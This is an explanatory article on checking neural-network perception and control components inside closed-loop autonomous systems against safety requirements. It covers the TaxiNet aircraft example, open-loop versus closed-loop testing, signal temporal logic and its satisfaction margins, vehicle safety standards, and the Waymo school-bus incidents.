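# Checking learned components inside control loops against safety requirements

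## What is a learned component in a control loop?

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data. It is usually a neural network, which is a function with many adjustable numbers that a training procedure tunes until the outputs fit a set of examples. Learned components are now used in machines that move. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) gives adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping assistance as everyday examples. In both, a network interprets the sensor data and conventional software steers or brakes based on the result. The car's movement then changes the later sensor input, and a system with this feedback is called a closed loop. Whether the car is safe depends on the network, the steering software, the tyres and the road together.

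Much of the research literature calls a learned component a "learning-enabled component". DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, defined the term for Assured Autonomy, a programme it announced in August 2017. DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* applies it to any component whose behaviour rests on knowledge that a learning process acquires and updates, including image classifiers, control policies and learned models of physics. DARPA (2017) argued that existing safety standards assumed a human operator and a system that stops learning once in service, and that proving safety by counting accidents could take millions of physical trials over decades. Within three years, teams had tried their tools on a taxiing aircraft, an off-road vehicle and an undersea vehicle, according to DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020). The workshop report *Engineering Reliable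 Autonomous Systems* (2026) includes an undersea vehicle from the programme among its case studies.

### The loop in four steps

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, write the loop as four equations. At each time step t:

- Sensing: oₜ = g(sₜ, eₜ). The sensor turns the true state s and the environment e into an observation o, such as a camera image.
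- Perception: ŝₜ = h(oₜ). The perception component turns the observation into an estimate of the state. The hat marks an estimate.
- Control: uₜ = π(ŝₜ). The controller picks an action u from the estimate.
- Motion: sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, uₜ). The plant, meaning the physical system under control, moves to its next state.

The state holds what matters for the task, typically position, heading and speed. The environment covers whatever else affects the picture, such as light and weather, and Peper and colleagues treat it as a random draw from an unknown distribution. Putting the four lines together gives

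sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, π(h(g(sₜ, eₜ)))).

The true state appears twice on the right-hand side because both the plant's next state and the camera image depend on it. Because the image depends on the state, a perception error at one moment affects the images that follow.

Running the equations from a starting state produces a trace, the record s₀, s₁, s₂, … of the system's states over time. A system requirement is a condition on traces, such as "the aircraft never leaves the taxiway". Engineers write these conditions precisely in temporal logic, a family of formal languages for statements about time. A requirement must hold only within the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the system is designed to work safely, such as daylight and dry tarmac. This domain restricts e, and often the starting state too.

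### Where the network sits

Training can supply the perception function h, the controller π, or a single function that replaces both.

When a control loop combines learned perception with a conventional controller, a network estimates the state and a rule written by an engineer acts on that estimate. The estimate has a physical meaning, such as distance from a line in metres, so a tester who knows the true value can measure the error directly.

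A learned controller can instead receive a measured state, such as position and speed from instruments. Tran and Xiang (2020), in *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems*, survey ways to prove such systems safe. They point out that a requirement on the network alone concerns its outputs, whereas a requirement on the loop concerns the states of the plant, so the proof must include the plant's equations of motion. Measured state keeps the input small. In the runway-steering example of Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, a controller that works from the state takes two input numbers, while one that works from a very coarse image takes 128. A range of positions is also easy to write down, unlike the set of all pixel patterns that look like a runway.

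An end-to-end design uses one network from sensor to action, uₜ = n(oₜ). *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the design from ALVINN, an early network that mapped road images to steering commands, to PilotNet, which learned the same task from human drivers with a modern image network. The paper adds that many systems now called "end-to-end" keep internal maps and object lists, and differ from older designs mainly in that training tunes everything towards the final driving plan. A single sensor-to-action network produces no state estimate to compare with the truth, so testers usually compare its steering with a human's.

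These designs are not sharply separated. The aircraft controller in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) began as a perception network followed by a steering rule. The rule and the network's last layer are both linear, so merging them gives a single network that maps images to rudder commands and behaves identically. Peper and colleagues study a simulated car that uses one network for vision and another for control to rock its way out of a valley.

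### An aircraft that follows a line

A recurring example in this field is TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system, built for Assured Autonomy, that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a runway or taxiway. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) describes how it works. A network takes each image from a forward-facing camera on the right wing and estimates the cross-track error (the distance from the centre line) and the heading error (the angle between the aircraft's nose and the line). A handwritten controller turns these two estimates into a steering angle. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the line. TaxiNet was a simple prototype and never a product, but later research still uses its task. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025), for example,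 uses it with a newer network.

Katz and colleagues give equations for a version of the task. Write p for the cross-track position in metres and θ for the heading error, with the right-hand side positive. In a time step Δt,

- p grows by v Δt sin θ,
- θ grows by (v/L) Δt tan φ,
- the steering angle is φ = −0.74 p̂ − 0.44 θ̂, with p̂ in metres and the angles in degrees.

The speed v is 5 metres per second and the distance L between the front and back wheels is 5 metres. With one image per second, the heading therefore changes by roughly the steering angle at each step.

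### What one error does to the next image

Suppose the aircraft is on the line and pointing straight, but for a single image the network's estimate is 1 metre too far to the right. The controller steers 0.74 degrees to the left. A second later the aircraft is still on the line, but the camera now points slightly left, so the next image differs from the one that would have followed a correct estimate. If the network's estimates are exact from then on, the controller starts to straighten the aircraft, which has meanwhile begun to drift. The aircraft is 6 centimetres off the line after two seconds and about 12 after five, and then it comes back as the loop corrects the error.

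When the error recurs in every image, its effect depends on whether its direction changes. If it alternates between a metre to the right and a metre to the left, the steering commands largely cancel and the aircraft stays within 10 centimetres of the line. If it is always a metre to the right, the controller steers until the estimate is zero, which leaves the aircraft a metre to the left of the line. A constant error of 2 metres would keep the aircraft in violation of Boeing's requirement. The average size of the error is 1 metre in both the alternating case and the constant 1-metre case. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) reports an average error of 1.185 metres for TaxiNet's position estimates, but that figure alone doesn't show whether the errors alternate or stay on one side.

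A network's errors can be lopsided. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) describes an aircraft whose wing-mounted camera gives the network different views from the two sides of the runway centerline. The network's errors are unusually large when the aircraft starts to the right of the centerline with a negative heading, and from some of these starts the aircraft leaves the runway.

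Errors can also grow, because their size may depend on where the aircraft is. Păsăreanu and colleagues built a coarse model in which the network's outputs become classes and the controller chooses between going straight, turning left and turning right. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) gives the boundaries. "Centre" means within 1.6 metres of the line, "right" runs from there to 4.8 metres and "far right" to 8, where the taxiway ends. "Straight" means within about 11.7 degrees. Here is a trace from that model in which the aircraft points right and the network outputs "centre, straight" three times running:

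| Step | True position | True heading | Network's output | Action | Next position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | centre | right | centre, straight | go straight | right |
| 2 | right | right | centre, straight | go straight | far right |
| 3 | far right | right | centre, straight | go straight | off the taxiway |

At the first step, the position estimate is correct and only the heading estimate is wrong. By the third step, the position estimate is off by two classes, although the output has not changed. The controller would have turned left and straightened the aircraft if the heading estimate had been correct at any step, or if the position estimate had been correct at the second or third.

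### Open-loop tests and the confusion matrix

How often such misreadings happen is normally a matter for an open-loop test. The tester runs the network on recorded or otherwise fixed inputs and compares each output with a known answer, and no output affects a later input. For a classifier the usual summary is a confusion matrix, a table of how often each true class receives each predicted label. Păsăreanu and colleagues give this one for TaxiNet's heading classes on 11,108 images:

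| True heading | Labelled straight | Labelled left | Labelled right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

The diagonal holds the correct answers, 70% of the total. Recall is the share of a class's images that get the correct label. It is 96% for "left" (2,010 out of 2,101) but only 52% for "right". Precision is the share of images with a given label that belong to that class. It is 46% for "left" and 87% for "right". In the loop, low recall for "right" means that an aircraft pointing right often gets no correction, as in the trace above. Low precision for "left" causes needless right turns, mostly when the aircraft is pointing straight.

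The matrix leaves out two things that matter in the loop. It does not record the order of the errors, so three misreadings in a row count the same as three scattered over an hour. It also does not capture the mix of true headings on a real taxiway, where the aircraft's steering determines how often it points to the right. The matrix's mix depends on which images were collected, and precision changes with the mix even if the network stays the same.

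### Why a network can pass and the system fail

A closed-loop test runs the network in the real or simulated system, lets its outputs drive the plant, and checks the resulting traces against the requirement. Fremont and colleagues did this for TaxiNet in a flight simulator, over about 4,000 runs of 30 seconds. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres of the runway centreline in the first ten seconds and stay there. It did so in 55.2% of runs and left the runway in 9.1%. When they repeated the failing cases with the true position and heading in place of the network's estimates, every one passed, so the failures came from perception rather than the controller.

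Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, ran open-loop and closed-loop tests on two public end-to-end steering networks, using 50 random simulated road scenarios. A network passed the open-loop test if its steering error averaged less than 2.5 degrees, and the closed-loop test if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane's centre. The results differed in 22 scenarios for one network and 17 for the other, and in each of these the network passed the open-loop test but failed the closed-loop test. In one scenario the error stayed below 1 degree on every image, yet the car strayed more than 1.5 metres from the lane's centre. Other thresholds would change the counts, and both networks drove poorly, each failing more than 40 of the 50 closed-loop runs. But the larger follow-up, *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace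 Their Online Testing?* (2021), reached the same result and found no class of situations in which the open-loop test could safely replace the closed-loop test.

Much stronger models show the same gap. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao et al., 2026) tested six leading driving models on 269 turns in three simulators that rebuild real streets from recordings. Four of the models had scores on NAVSIM, a popular benchmark that scores short driving plans made from recorded scenes, and they planned 86–95% of turns successfully there. The same four completed only 9–68% of turns when driving by themselves, depending on the model and the simulator, even though the rule for success was more lenient. The recorded human drives passed 88–100%, so the turns were feasible.

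Their explanation is that every situation on NAVSIM lies on or near a human driver's path, and the model's mistakes cannot move the car away from it. In the simulators, the models' small heading errors carried the car off that path. When Gao and colleagues rotated the car by 4 degrees at the entrance to a junction, three of the models failed between a fifth and a third of the turns they had otherwise passed, but only when the rotation was to one particular side. When they corrected each plan by the car's current heading error, typically under 2 degrees, the models passed about half of the previously failed turns that were retested.

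In networks that learn by imitation, this problem is called compounding error, because small mistakes add up until the system is far from anything in its training data. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that compounding error can be severe even when the plant is stable, meaning that disturbances die out by themselves. It constructs problems in which any smooth, deterministic imitator that learns only from demonstrations has a larger error in operation than the best achievable error on the demonstrator's own states, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. These problems are a worst case, and the paper also shows that ordinary imitation limits this growth if the demonstrations spread widely enough over the possible states.

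Open-loop scores can also be too harsh. Guan and colleagues note that a plan may lose marks for differing from the human's even if it is just as safe or safer. Closed-loop results have a different weakness, which is that they depend on the simulator and the details of the controller. In the tests by Gao and colleagues, five models had a home benchmark, meaning one that their developers had trained or reported on. These models passed an average of 64% of the turns on their home benchmark and 36% on the other two.

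## How are safety requirements on behaviour over time written?

Most safety requirements start out less precise than the one in the simulator test of TaxiNet, which gave a distance and a deadline. For example, "the car keeps a safe distance" doesn't specify what distance is safe, how long the car must keep it, or whether a half-second lapse violates the requirement. An engineer who writes the requirement in temporal logic has to settle these points, because each formula combines exact statements about a single moment with operators for time.

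### Always, eventually and until

Let φ and ψ stand for statements that are true or false at each moment, such as "the aircraft is on the taxiway". Temporal logic has three main operators:

- G φ, "always φ" (G for "globally"): φ is true now and at every later moment.
- F φ, "eventually φ" (F for "future"): φ is true now or at some later moment.
- φ U ψ, "φ until ψ": ψ becomes true at some moment, and φ is true at every moment before that.

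"Until" is enough to define "eventually" and "always". "Eventually φ" is the same as "true until φ", and "always φ" is the same as "not eventually not φ".

Signal temporal logic (STL) adds numbers. In STL a basic statement compares a measured quantity with a threshold, in the form f(s) ≥ 0, where s is the state. Each operator can also carry a time window, counted in seconds from the current moment. G₀₋₅ φ means that φ holds throughout the next five seconds. With p for the cross-track position, the TaxiNet rule (within 1.5 metres of the line from the tenth second of a 30-second run) becomes

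G₁₀₋₃₀ (1.5 − |p| ≥ 0).

Operators can be nested. The formula G₀₋₆₀ (|p| > 1.5 → F₀₋₅ (|p| ≤ 1.5)) allows the aircraft to stray from the line, as long as it returns within five seconds each time. The arrow means "if … then". Checking this formula requires a 65-second trace, because an excursion that begins at the 60th second may last until the 65th.

### The satisfaction margin

STL gives two kinds of answer about a trace, as *On the Robustness of Temporal Properties for Stochastic Models* (2013) explains. One is yes or no. The other is a number for how far the trace is from the opposite answer. The literature calls this number "robustness", and it is called the satisfaction margin here to keep it apart from a network's robustness to altered images. The margin of a formula comes from the margins of its parts:

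| Formula | Margin |
|---|---|
| f(s) ≥ 0 | the value of f(s) |
| not φ | minus the margin of φ |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of the two margins |
| φ or ψ | the larger of the two margins |
| always φ, in a window | the minimum of φ's margin over the window |
| eventually φ, in a window | the maximum of φ's margin over the window |

For each moment in the window, the margin calculation for "φ until ψ" takes the smaller of ψ's margin at that moment and φ's lowest margin up to then. The margin of the whole formula is the largest of these values.

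*Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) states as a theorem that a trace meets the requirement if its margin is positive and breaks it if its margin is negative. In general, a trace with a margin of exactly zero may do either. Testers can also use the margin to rank traces that have the same yes-or-no answer. If the limit is 1.5 metres from the line, an aircraft that stays within 0.2 metres has a margin of 1.3 metres, and one that reaches 1.4 metres has a margin of 0.1 metres, so a tester looking for failures would vary the second run next.

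### A cruise-control requirement

A standard example comes from ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition among tools that try to prove control systems safe. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe a car that follows another car under the control of a small neural network. Ten times a second the network receives the car's own speed, the gap to the lead car, the difference in speed and two fixed settings, and it outputs an acceleration. The lead car then brakes, with a commanded acceleration of −2. Reading distances in metres and speeds in metres per second, the requirement is

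G₀₋₅ (gap − (10 + 1.4 v) ≥ 0),

where v is the following car's speed. The safe distance is therefore 10 metres plus the distance the car covers in 1.4 seconds.

The benchmark allows a range of starting states. The lead car starts between 90 and 110 metres along the road and the following car between 10 and 11, so the gap is between 79 and 100 metres. The following car's speed is between 30 and 30.2 metres per second, which makes the safe distance 52 to 52.28 metres. The starting margin is therefore at least 79 − 52.28 = 26.72 metres and at most 100 − 52 = 48 metres. The tools try to prove that the margin stays at or above zero for five seconds from every start in these ranges.

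In this invented trace, which breaks the rule, the gap starts at 80 metres and a faulty controller commands an acceleration of +2 while the lead car brakes. The numbers follow the benchmark's equations of motion, with air drag left out. In these equations, a car takes about half a second to respond to a command.

| Time (s) | Speed v | Gap | Safe distance | Gap minus safe distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
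| 0 | 30.0 | 80.0 | 52.0 | 28.0 |
| 1 | 31.1 | 81.1 | 53.6 | 27.5 |
| 2 | 33.0 | 79.0 | 56.2 | 22.8 |
| 3 | 35.0 | 73.0 | 59.0 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 37.0 | 63.0 | 61.8 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 39.0 | 49.0 | 64.6 | −15.6 |

The requirement uses "always", so its margin is the lowest value in the last column, −15.6 metres. The car breaks the rule just after the fourth second because the gap shrinks and the safe distance grows with speed. If the requirement covered only the first four seconds, its margin would be 1.2 metres and the car would meet it.

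The cars do not collide in this trace, since they are still 49 metres apart at the end. Sasaki and colleagues describe the benchmark in words as a check for a collision within five seconds, but the formula requires much more. A proof of the formula rules out a collision in those five seconds, but a trace can violate the formula without a collision.

A controller can also meet the formula without reacting to the lead car. Suppose the following car holds its speed. From the worst start (a gap of 79 metres, with the lead car at 32 and the following car at 30.2), the benchmark's equations give a gap of about 67 metres and a margin of about 15 after five seconds. The margin is still positive because the lead car starts out faster and the initial gap is large. If the lead car kept braking, the margin would reach zero after about 6.6 seconds. So a controller that speeds up at the wrong time violates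 the five-second requirement, as in the table, but one that never reacts meets it and would violate only a longer version, such as one of seven seconds.

### What the margin leaves out

A minimum depends on a single moment, so a car that is 2 metres too close gets a margin of −2 whether this lasts a tenth of a second or a minute. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* offers an alternative that takes account of the rest of the trace. Minimum and maximum also have kinks where the deciding moment changes, and gradient-based search works poorly there. *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020) addresses this problem.

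The choice of units also affects the margin. In another ARCH-COMP benchmark, two aircraft have a near mid-air collision if they are less than 100 feet apart vertically and less than 500 feet apart horizontally. Enough separation in either direction keeps them safe, so the margin is the larger of (vertical distance − 100) and (horizontal distance − 500). This formula weights vertical and horizontal feet equally, although a foot of vertical distance matters more for safety. In a benchmark with a small wheeled vehicle, the target is a range of positions, headings and speeds, and the margin compares metres with radians. Rescaling one of these quantities can change the size of the margin and the ranking of two traces, but it never changes whether a trace passes.

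### Reaching a goal and avoiding danger

An aircraft that never moves satisfies the requirement that it always stay on the taxiway. To rule out such solutions, engineers add a goal to "always" requirements. The ARCH-COMP benchmarks contain the two kinds of condition separately. In one benchmark, a cart on a spring must keep all four of its state variables between −2 and 2 for 20 seconds. In another, a wheeled vehicle must be close to the origin, nearly at rest and facing the right way within 10 seconds.

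A reach-avoid requirement joins the two with "until". For an aircraft on a taxiway that ends 8 metres from the line, it could be

(8 − |p| ≥ 0) U₀₋₁₂₀ (the aircraft is at the holding point).

The aircraft must reach the holding point within two minutes and stay on the taxiway until then. A stationary aircraft violates this requirement, and so does one that cuts across the grass. The requirement doesn't restrict what the aircraft does after it arrives. If the aircraft has to stay there, the goal needs its own "always", such as "always at the holding point for the next ten seconds".

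### Requirements with probabilities

For a system with a camera, "never" is often more than anyone can show. Mitra and colleagues give the usual alternative for the taxiing aircraft, written in PCTL, a temporal logic with probabilities:

P=? (F (|p| > d)).

This query returns the probability that the aircraft is ever more than d metres from the line. Replacing the question mark with a limit, as in P ≤ 0.001, turns the query into a requirement.

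A probability like this needs a time limit, even though the formula has none. Suppose the aircraft has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leaving the taxiway at each one-second step, independently of the other steps. The chance that it has left at least once is about 3.5% after an hour and 97% after a hundred hours, and it keeps rising towards 100%. The requirement must also state whether the percentage refers to time or to runs. An aircraft that spends one second on the grass in every run of 1,000 seconds is on the taxiway 99.9% of the time but fails every run. The answer holds only for the mix of light and weather that the engineer assumed.

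### Where the thresholds come from

The numbers in these requirements come from outside the logic. In one case study in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a simulated factory robot hangs from a gantry near a human worker, and the required separation comes from safety standards for robots that share a workspace with people. For cars, the natural source is traffic law. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) cites temporal-logic versions of the rules for interstates, intersections and shipping. Exceptions to the rules are a large part of the work. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) surveys literature that includes a paper on exceptions alone and a system that uses a language model to draft the formulas.

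Safety standards for cars contain few numbers of this kind. They mostly set out what a manufacturer has to argue and document. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers cars that are dangerous although nothing in them has broken. It defines its subject as the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies". These include poor performance by an electronic element, such as a network that misses a pedestrian, and poor specification of either the element or the whole vehicle's intended behaviour. A badly chosen formula is therefore a hazard under the standard. The 2022 edition is current, and a second was still a working draft in July 2026, according to the listing for ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2026).

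Two other documents cover learned components in more detail. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is about AI in road vehicles. It calls for developers to derive the AI element's safety requirements from the vehicle's, control the quality of the training data, and keep checking performance after release. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers autonomous products as a whole. It calls for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe. The argument has to cover machine learning where the product uses it. UL 4600 sets no pass mark for driving performance, so the manufacturer has to choose the thresholds and defend them.

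The newest rules are in a framework for automated driving that the United Nations' forum for vehicle regulations approved in June 2026. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, prove compliance with traffic rules, and monitor performance in service. The automated driving system must also drive at least as well as a competent human. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) adds that the evidence must combine results from simulation, test tracks and real roads. These requirements apply to the vehicle and its maker, and a learned component has to meet them as part of the vehicle.

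UN News expected the rules to take effect within about a month, but the version for countries that approve vehicles before sale will take longer. United Nations (2026) notified governments of this draft regulation on 30 July 2026 and gave them six months to object, so it cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027. It becomes binding only if no more than a fifth of them object. The United States is not part of the agreement behind this regulation and follows a parallel text, a Global Technical Regulation. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, invited public comments on the proposal for that text in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

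The requirement "at least as well as a competent human" still has to be written as a formula before anyone can check it against a trace. Traffic law is more specific, but even one of its simplest rules takes a lot of work to translate.

### Stopping for a school bus

In the United States, a driver who comes up to a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out must stop, and must stay stopped until the signals end. The stop arm is a sign that swings out from the bus's left side. The following symbols are enough for a first formula:

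- S: the bus is standing with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.
- E: the car has just come within 50 metres of a bus for which S is true.
- H: the car is standing still.

The rule "when you meet a stopped school bus, stop" might be written as G (E → F₀₋₁₀ H). Here G means "at all times", E is true at the moment the car comes within 50 metres of the bus, F₀₋₁₀ means "at some point in the next ten seconds", and H is true while the car is stopped. The distance and time limit are only illustrations. The formula does not capture the rule, because a car can satisfy it by stopping for a second and then driving on past the children.

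Something close to this happened in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a driverless Waymo taxi that came out of a side street and stopped at the right-hand side of a bus. It then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and continued past the extended stop arm.

The duty to remain stopped needs an "until". The ordinary "until" would require the signals to end at some point, and the car would be at fault if a bus broke down with its lights on. Logicians therefore use "weak until", written W: φ W ψ means that φ holds until ψ does, or for ever if ψ never does. With P for "the car has not passed the bus", the rule is now

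G (E → (P W not S) and F₀₋₁₀ (H W not S)).

The part with P covers a car that overshoots and stops on the far side. This version is still incomplete, because no driver can obey it if the lights come on when the car is 10 metres away at 35 miles per hour. Hard braking from that speed takes about 15 metres. Many states also exempt oncoming traffic on a divided road, so E has to include the road's layout.

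### When two rules conflict

According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its cars sometimes stopped for a school bus and then moved off to clear the road because the software classified them as being in the way of the bus. The cars were following another rule, which keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The behaviour began after an update changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. That update reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the behaviour and no collisions. It updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025 and filed the recall in December.

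In temporal logic, the features amount to a second requirement that a car blocking a priority vehicle must move out of the way within some time limit. Each requirement is sensible alone, but when the blocked vehicle is a school bus with its signals on for longer than the time limit, no trace satisfies both, and their combined margin is negative whatever the car does.

Engineers usually resolve such a conflict either by writing an exception into the weaker rule, so that it applies only when S is false, or by ranking the rules, as in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*. Its planner compares possible manoeuvres by how badly they violate the most important rule, and uses the next rule only to break ties. Waymo's remedy has the same effect for this pair of rules, because the updated software no longer prioritises clearing the way over staying stopped for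 a school bus. Ranking is easier to extend when there are dozens of rules, but somebody has to decide the order. Conflicts are common enough that *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for automated driving, gives each scenario several objectives in STL instead of one.

### A formula that depends on recognition

Other incidents have a different cause. On 12 January 2026, two months after the update, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for an oncoming school bus that was picking up children. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US accident investigation agency, reports that the car's software sent a remote human assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. It was daylight,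 with clear weather and a dry road.

The bus rule failed here because the car acted on a wrong estimate of S, not because of a conflict. S stands for a fact about the bus, but the car can act only on an estimate of it, which on this occasion came from a person. The trace violates the formula when checked with the true S but satisfies it when checked with the estimate, because "H until not S" stops requiring H as soon as the answer is "No". A monitor inside the car that used the same estimate would have reported no violation.

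The cruise-control formula also depends on perception, but it uses an estimated distance, so an error of 2 metres in the gap shifts the margin by 2 metres. S is either true or false. An engineer can code it as +1 or −1 to fit it into STL, but the resulting margin no longer measures how close the car came to a violation. S is also hard to estimate from a single image, because a flashing lamp is dark part of the time and an active signal can appear to be off. "Flashing" is itself a condition over time, which requires the lamp to light up repeatedly, at least once every second or so. Seshia, Desai and colleagues argue in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* that a precise specification is possible for the braking or stopping of the whole vehicle but may be impossible for a task that imitates human sight, such as object detection, their main example.

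After the recall, NHTSA opened a formal query in November 2026 into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the update had fixed the defect and what caused the later incidents. Most of the recorded violations came after the update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Schools had documented 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. Waymo replied that it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). The Austin incident makes it plausible that recognition problems caused some of the later incidents, but NHTSA has not yet established their causes.

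Austin's school district had proposed a simpler measure. According to an email from NHTSA to Waymo, the district asked the company to stop operating while pupils were being picked up and dropped off. This would have changed the operational design domain but not the software. The cars would have encountered far fewer school buses, so they would rarely have had to apply the rule.

### Checking the requirement itself

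A trace can also meet the bus rule because no bus appears in it. The formula has the form "if E, then …", so it is true if E never happens. Engineers call a requirement met this way "vacuously" true, and the remedy is to count how often E happens. For example, a company could report a million miles without a violation, but this would be little evidence that its cars obey the rule unless the company also reported how many stopped school buses they had met.

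Seshia and colleagues' own example has a similar gap. Their formula for an emergency braking system is G (moving → distance > Δ), where Δ is the minimum safe distance to any obstacle. The formula includes the condition "moving" because a pedestrian may walk right up to a car waiting at a crossing, which is not the car's fault. But a car that never moves also satisfies the formula, and so does one that brakes to a halt on a motorway for no reason, provided that nothing comes within Δ before it stops. A second requirement, such as reaching the destination in a reasonable time, excludes the car that never moves. Excluding the car that stops on the motorway takes a rule against needless braking, which requires a definition of "needless".

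Such choices are still needed when the requirement is a comparison with human drivers. The Waymo car was one of six vehicles that passed the bus in Austin. Before Waymo decided on the recall, its safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. A requirement to match typical drivers would have been weaker than the law here, which is presumably one reason the UN rules refer to a competent driver and also require compliance with traffic rules.

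Some omissions in requirements show up only on real hardware. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a robotic arm for catching space debris. Engineers wrote 20 requirements for it, on matters such as the choice of grasping point, collisions and grip force, in a restricted form of English that software translates into temporal logic. They checked the requirements in simulation and on a physical test rig. Some that had looked satisfactory in simulation did not fit what the physical arm could do.

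## Why is correct perception hard to define?

The school-bus rule is precise once somebody supplies S, the fact that a bus is standing with its signals on. A requirement for the perception component alone would have to state which camera images show such a bus. Requirements of this kind are easy to write for some networks. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) gives the example of a network that should output the largest of its inputs. The output is correct if it is at least as large as every input and equal to one of them. This test can be applied to any inputs, including new ones, but nobody has written a comparable test for "this image contains a pedestrian".

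### Why a specification may be impossible

In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) asked how to specify a module that distinguishes humans from other objects. They thought such a specification would be hard to write, and perhaps impossible if the task involves a version of the Turing test, which checks whether a machine can pass for a person. On this view, the correct answer is whatever a competent person would see in the picture, so a complete formal specification would have to reproduce human judgement.

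*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) argues that if engineers could describe every possible stop sign in terms of pixels, they could program the detector directly and would not need machine learning. This holds for classification because the requirement is itself a yes-or-no question about the image, so a program that evaluated a formula for it would already be a perfect classifier, though perhaps a slow one. It doesn't hold for every task. The requirement to keep a safe following distance can be written in one line, but the controller that meets it may still need training, because checking a distance is much easier than choosing an acceleration.

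This argument rests on experience rather than proof. In practice, it favours writing the requirement for the whole vehicle, as in the emergency-braking formula of the previous section. A tester can measure the distance in that formula with a tape measure or read it from a simulator's records, without checking what the network detected. For the component, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry suggest that a "likely specification", inferred from examples of behaviour, is good enough for testing.

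Stating the requirement for the whole vehicle works best when the rule treats all objects alike, but many rules don't. A car should brake hard for a child but not for a plastic bag, so the vehicle's formula, like the bus rule, still depends on a category defined by people.

### The grounding problem

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) examines how the lack of a complete specification affects the use of ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for malfunctions in electronics and software. The standard assumes that engineers specify each component completely and then check it against the specification. Without a complete specification, only about half of the recommended checking and testing methods still apply, weighted by how strongly the standard recommends them. That figure assumes that people can read how the software works, which they rarely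 can with a neural network.

They argue that a set of labelled training images cannot serve as the specification, because it covers only the images in it, whereas a specification covers every input of a given kind. They propose partial specifications instead. A sufficient condition identifies some definite pedestrians, for example anything standing up with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected, but it misses a person in a wheelchair. A necessary condition, such as being less than 8 feet tall, rules out some things that are not pedestrians, though most dogs and dustbins also meet it.

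The sufficient condition is easy to write in logic:

Pedestrian(x) if x has parts l, l′, a, a′, t, h with Leg(l), Leg(l′), Arm(a), Arm(a′), Torso(t), Head(h), all connected.

But a computer cannot evaluate the formula on an image until somebody defines "leg" in terms of pixels, and "leg" is as hard to define as "pedestrian". Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. They suggest using a specification language closer to images, such as one based on a jointed wire-frame figure that software tries to fit to the picture. The best-known method of this type learns part of its figure from examples, so some of the specification would itself come from training.

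Partial conditions are still useful. If the detector is unsure about an object, the car can treat it as a pedestrian whenever it is under 8 feet tall, though this will sometimes make the car needlessly cautious. For plain obstacle avoidance, safety may only require detecting whether an object is present, and Salay and Czarnecki think engineers could specify this completely.

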